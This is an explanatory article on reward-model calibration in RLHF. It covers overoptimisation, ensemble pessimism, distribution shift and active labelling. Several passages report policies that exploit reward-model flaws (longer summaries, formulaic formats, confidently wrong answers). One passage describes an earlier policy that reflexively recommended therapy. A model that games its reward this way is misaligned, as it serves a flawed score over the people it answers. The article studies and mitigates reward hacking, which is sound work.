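Calibration error is averaged over a particular set of pairs, so a serious but rare error hardly affects it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses has a flaw that raises its score by 5 points, although people like these responses no more than the others. All other scores are equal and correct. About 0.2% of held-out pairs contain a flawed response, to which the reward model gives a 99% win probability instead of 50%. These pairs add only 0.1 percentage points to ECE.

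Policy training can make the flaw common. Under the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty, the share of flawed responses rises from 0.1% to 13% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.5. In almost every comparison between a response from the β = 0.5 policy and one from the starting model, the reward model is overconfident by 49 percentage points.

Best-of-n sampling only picks from responses the starting model already writes. If the scores for each prompt were right on average at every level, the chosen response would be as good as its score implies. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses usually comes from roughly the top 0.1% of scores, where a held-out test has few pairs or none. Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it can change which kinds of response earn a given score.

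### Predicted and actual preference

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) directly compared a reward model's predictions with people's choices. The researchers trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, labellers preferred them less often than the model predicted, and eventually they preferred them less as the predicted preference rose.

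A reward model can have such weaknesses even if it does well on ordinary pairs. In the same research, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers nearly as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%), but it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries.

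Collecting new human judgements for every policy is slow, so Bai and colleagues also used a test that needs none. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies of seven sizes against one reward model and scored the responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. For example, if one model scores a policy 2 points above the initial policy and the other scores it 1 point above, the implied win probabilities are 88% and 73%. The scores stayed closer together with larger reward models.

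This test can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that both reward models started from networks with the same pretraining data, which probably made them more alike. The divergence therefore suggests overconfidence, but agreement between the two models isn't evidence that people would agree with them.

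Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. They put the results on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two ratings is proportional to the log-odds of winning. The reward model's predicted ratings were well above those based on the workers' choices, and the researchers suggest three reasons:

- The predictions came from single responses added to existing conversations, whereas in the workers' tests the policies had written the earlier turns too.
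- Margins may not add up across snapshots, so the predicted lead of a late snapshot over an early one may be too large.
- The reward model may simply be wrong about the policy's responses.

Scoring the workers' actual conversations removed a significant part of the gap. Replacing the scores with the reward model's pick in each comparison made little difference, which suggests that rescaling the margins wouldn't have removed the rest. But picks can exaggerate win rates too, because a model that gives the newer snapshot a 70% chance of winning every comparison would pick it every time.

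Better responses are also harder to compare. A reward model trained on data from several stages of the project was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial models, 70% on pairs from models that had used an earlier reward model to select their responses, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Like the lower accuracy on high-scoring pairs described earlier, this drop doesn't prove miscalibration.

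The confidently wrong cases mentioned earlier are more worrying. In the worst one, someone asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model strongly favoured a detailed explanation over an admission of ignorance, even though the explanation put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had written the explanation, but a policy that produced such answers would earn high rewards and learn to produce more of them.

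One warning sign is a policy whose scores lie at the edge of the range in the comparison data. In an earlier stage of the project, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of that range, while its helpfulness scores were well inside it. Policies from this stage often recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues addressed this by collecting new comparisons with their latest policies, retraining the reward model on old and new data, and repeating the process roughly every week. In a controlled test, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another on an equally large mixture that included newer comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The researchers expected the new data to improve calibration at high scores, but this test measured only policy quality.

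### Shifted prompts and responses

Policy training changes the responses but usually not the prompts, so it matters which kind of change a reward model tolerates. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested this on a public reward model by translating the prompts, the responses or both in a dataset of English summaries into French, Spanish and German. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident in every bin.

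| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

Translating only the responses lowered the model's accuracy by almost 7 points but apparently lowered its confidence by only about 1. The model was already badly calibrated in English, and its calibration became worse because its confidence barely adjusted to the harder task.

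LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence fell to match accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. However, a model can be well calibrated on nonsense by giving each of two responses about a 50% chance of being preferred, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original labels may no longer apply to such text.

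Reward models can remain well calibrated under some distribution shifts. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and found them well calibrated both on similar pairs and on summaries of news articles. But tests on news articles or random word changes probably understate the miscalibration that occurs under optimisation, because they don't use text selected for its high scores, as a policy's responses are.

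The same selection undermines one way of detecting unfamiliar responses. LeVine and colleagues computed an energy score, −ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), under which pairs with higher rewards count as more familiar. It distinguished pairs with translated responses from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Training a policy to earn high rewards would make its responses count as more familiar, even if they were strange. The energy score also changes if the reward model adds a constant to every score for a prompt, which pairwise training allows.

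### Pessimistic rewards

If several reward models are trained on the same data, they may make different mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Pessimistic methods use this by lowering the reward where the models' scores differ:

1. Train several reward models, usually with different random seeds.
2. Compute each model's margin for a new response over a reference response to the same prompt.
3. Take the mean of these margins and subtract a multiple of their spread.
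4. Train the policy on the result, normally with a KL penalty as well.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the variance as the measure of spread. With k reward models and m_j(y) as model j's margin for response y, the reward is

R(y) = m̄(y) − λ · (1/k) Σ (m_j(y) − m̄(y))²,

where m̄ is the mean margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler alternative uses the lowest of the k margins. The table compares these rewards for three responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

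| Response | Five margins over the reference | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Response A exploits an error in one of the five models. The plain mean ranks it above B, while both pessimistic rewards rank it below B. If response C exploits an error that all five models share, none of the three methods helps.

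The margins over a reference are needed because each reward model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. Suppose two models give response A margins of 2 and 0 over the reference, and both give response B a margin of 0.8. The pessimistic reward, which is the mean minus one standard deviation, is 0 for A and 0.8 for B. If the second model adds 2 to all its scores for this prompt, its win probabilities don't change, but the raw scores become 2 and 2 for A, and 0.8 and 2.8 for B. The pessimistic reward computed from these raw scores is 2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the arbitrary constant makes the worse response win.

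Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a fixed dataset before comparing models. This removes one constant per model, but not constants that vary from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero. Another method is to subtract the score of a reference response. A response identical to the reference then has a margin of 0 in every model, so it receives no penalty for disagreement between models. Pessimism therefore draws the policy towards the reference, which makes an ordinary response from the starting model a sensible reference.

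The reward models also need a common scale. Suppose two models rank all responses in the same order, but one model's margins are twice as large. A response with margins of 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a better one with margins of 4 and 8 has a standard deviation of 2. The penalty therefore grows with quality, even though both models rank the second response higher. Fitting a temperature to each model on the same held-out choices removes this difference in scale.

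Even a uniform error in scale matters if the penalty uses the variance. Doubling every margin doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same balance. A value of λ that works well for one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another. A standard deviation penalty doubles along with the mean, so λ can stay the same.

### How well do ensembles work?

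*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested groups of five small reward models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human raters, both to label the training pairs and to score the final responses. In some tests, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score eventually fell as the mean score rose. Optimising the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented this.

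Pessimism alone didn't fully prevent overoptimisation with PPO, but it did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. The variance penalty also limited the growth in disagreement among the five reward models. With noisy labels, the variance among them rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimised their mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty.

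These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles. Training made five passes through the data, which encourages memorisation, especially of wrong labels. A better-trained single model might have narrowed the gap. The gold model also defines what counts as good, so the experiment can't reveal biases in human choices that every reward model would learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about 1 point or less. But in the summarisation and helpfulness tasks, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.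 Their rankings diverged further as policy training continued.

Ensembles of separately pretrained models protected against overoptimisation better than ensembles that shared pretraining, and both did better than single models, but neither eliminated the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble tended to give these habits high scores, so their scores didn't differ enough to trigger a penalty.

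Gleave and Irving tested more directly whether the ensemble's spread predicts its error. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all of their human data, then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle's probabilities. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error and correlate it with the variance of its members' predictions. The correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. At best, the spread explained about 13% of the variation in error, even though Gleave and Irving's reward models had well-calibrated win probabilities. The researchers suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network.

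The memory and compute that ensembles require push developers towards even more similar models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites these requirements as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares one network among all members, gives each its own final linear layer, and uses the lowest score. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of lightweight ensembles found that members with their own small sets of adapter weights inside the network protected better against reward hacking than members with only separate final layers. This fits the explanation that members need to differ in more than their last layer.

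### Disagreement among people is not model uncertainty

An ensemble can help separate disagreement among people from model uncertainty. If p_j is model j's win probability for a pair and p̄ is the average over the ensemble, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of p_j.

The left side is the total uncertainty about one person's vote. If each p_j is a good estimate of the agreement rate, the average on the right represents disagreement among people and the variance represents model uncertainty.

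| Win probabilities in the ensemble | Total | Disagreement among people | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half give 10%, half give 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

More data would resolve most of the uncertainty in the second row but none of it in the first.

Penalising the two kinds of uncertainty serves different purposes. A penalty on model uncertainty guards against errors in the reward and should shrink as the developer collects more data. A penalty on disagreement among people reflects the developer's judgement that a policy should avoid divisive responses, and it remains even if the reward model is perfect. If a developer penalises total uncertainty, the policy may learn to be evasive on every topic that people disagree about. The developer might mistake this for caution about unfamiliar responses and collect more comparisons, which wouldn't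 help.

The opposite mistake is to treat an ensemble that represents different tastes, like that of Halpern and colleagues, as protection against reward hacking. Some of its members may score long answers higher and others short ones, yet all may give high scores to the same misleading answer. A developer who wants both kinds of protection needs two measures of spread and two penalties.

The separation also depends on the quality of the individual models. If every model gives 50% because none has learned the relevant preference, the formula attributes all of the uncertainty to disagreement among people.

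*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that represents both kinds of uncertainty. The network turns each response into a set of non-negative factors, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The factors are random to represent noise in people's preferences, and the weights are random to represent model uncertainty. The method also favours solutions in which only a few factors matter, to discourage the model from relying on shortcuts such as length.

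Duan and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces overoptimisation, but this doesn't establish that its uncertainty estimates are accurate, because using fewer factors could help on its own. The training data also records only the winner of each comparison, which makes a spread hard to identify, as discussed earlier. The method models uncertainty only in the weights on the factors, so its estimate can miss errors in the network that computes them.

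### Sending uncertain pairs to a person

A developer can use a reward model to label easy pairs and send the rest to a person or a stronger AI judge. If a person's label costs 1 unit and a wrong label costs 10, using the model's label is cheaper when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The developer should therefore accept labels with a win probability above 90% and send the other pairs to people, but this rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

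In the earlier ECE example, we can assume that each of the 1,000 invented pairs has a correct answer that a person can reliably identify. In 300 pairs, the reward model gives one answer a probability of more than 90%, averaging 96%, but that answer is correct in only 81% of those pairs.

| Rule | Pairs sent to people | Wrong labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 90%, as the developer expects it to work | 700 | 12 | 820 |
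| Accept above 90%, as it actually works | 700 | 57 | 1,270 |
| Send every pair to people | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With the miscalibrated model, the rule costs more than not using a reward model at all. Temperature scaling with the best value found earlier, T = 2.03, lowers the average probability for these 300 pairs from 96% to 83%, so the same rule would send most or all of them to people. Only pairs with an original probability of about 99% or higher would pass.

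A developer with a fixed budget for human labels can instead send annotators the pairs with the least confident predictions until the budget runs out. As in the content moderation example from *Safety-Flag*, only the order of the probabilities then matters, so temperature scaling doesn't change which pairs are sent. But the developer still needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many errors remain.

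A threshold can also stop working when the responses change. In LeVine and colleagues' test, translating the responses raised the error rate from 28% to 34%, while average confidence apparently hardly fell. A fixed threshold would probably have sent about as many pairs to people as before and let more errors through. After policy training, the developer should check the threshold against human judgements of the new policy's responses.

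Asking one more person doesn't help if the uncertainty comes from differences in taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the reward model correctly gives it 70%. Choosing A matches a randomly chosen user's preference 70% of the time, but following one randomly chosen labeller matches it only 58% of the time. Sending a pair to a person is useful when that person has relevant information that the reward model lacks, so a measure of model uncertainty is a better way to decide which pairs to send than a small margin. The same applies to a stronger AI judge, which may be better at finding errors in a proof but can't settle a difference in taste.

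### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning uses the current reward model to choose which comparisons people should label next. The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, picks pairs with win probabilities close to 50%, but people may just disagree about those pairs. In the earlier table, if every model gives a pair 50%, a vote on it can't show which model is right. If half give 10% and half give 90%, one vote provides about half a bit of information about which half is right.

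Gleave and Irving tested three ways of choosing 4,096 comparisons from the Reddit data. One used uncertainty sampling, one chose pairs where the ensemble's probabilities varied most, and one chose the pair given the highest reward by a randomly picked member of the ensemble. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to large differences in how much people disagree from pair to pair, and the failure of the ensemble methods mainly to poor uncertainty estimates.

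Christiano and colleagues had more success with simulated robots and Atari games, where choosing comparisons by ensemble variance helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Their reward models didn't share a pretrained language model, so they may have differed more from each other. Gleave and Irving also chose only from existing pairs, and active learning might help more if it could generate new ones.

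Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that active selection can itself spoil the calibration of language models that label pairs in place of people. Suppose such a judge gives one response a 70% probability of being preferred in every pair of a large group, while the true agreement rate is 60% in half the pairs and 80% in the other half. The judge is calibrated on the group as a whole, but if the selection method mostly picks pairs from the first half, the judge is overconfident by almost 10 points on the pairs it labels.

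Du and colleagues model the judge's log-odds as the human margin plus a bias term, and estimate both together from judge labels and a smaller set of human labels. They then choose pairs that help separate the two. If a judge is biased towards long answers and people also tend to prefer them, the judge's choice between a long answer and a short one is weak evidence of how much people value length. With one feature for human preference and one for bias, the judge's labels provide only 1 − ρ² of the information they would provide if the bias were known, where ρ measures how closely the features vary together across the selected pairs. At ρ = 0.9, that is 19%. The method also prioritises the errors that would change the policy most.

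Du and colleagues tested the method with 17 judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The method reduced the average loss from acting on the learned reward by 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. They calculated this loss for a proxy policy, so the result doesn't show how much better people would find a language model trained on the data.

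Fitting a temperature to human labels on actively chosen pairs can also give the wrong value. If the selection method favours pairs the reward model is likely to get wrong, the fitted temperature will be too high for ordinary pairs. Developers can avoid this by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs for calibration. A random sample of the current policy's responses would also show whether the probabilities are still calibrated after training.
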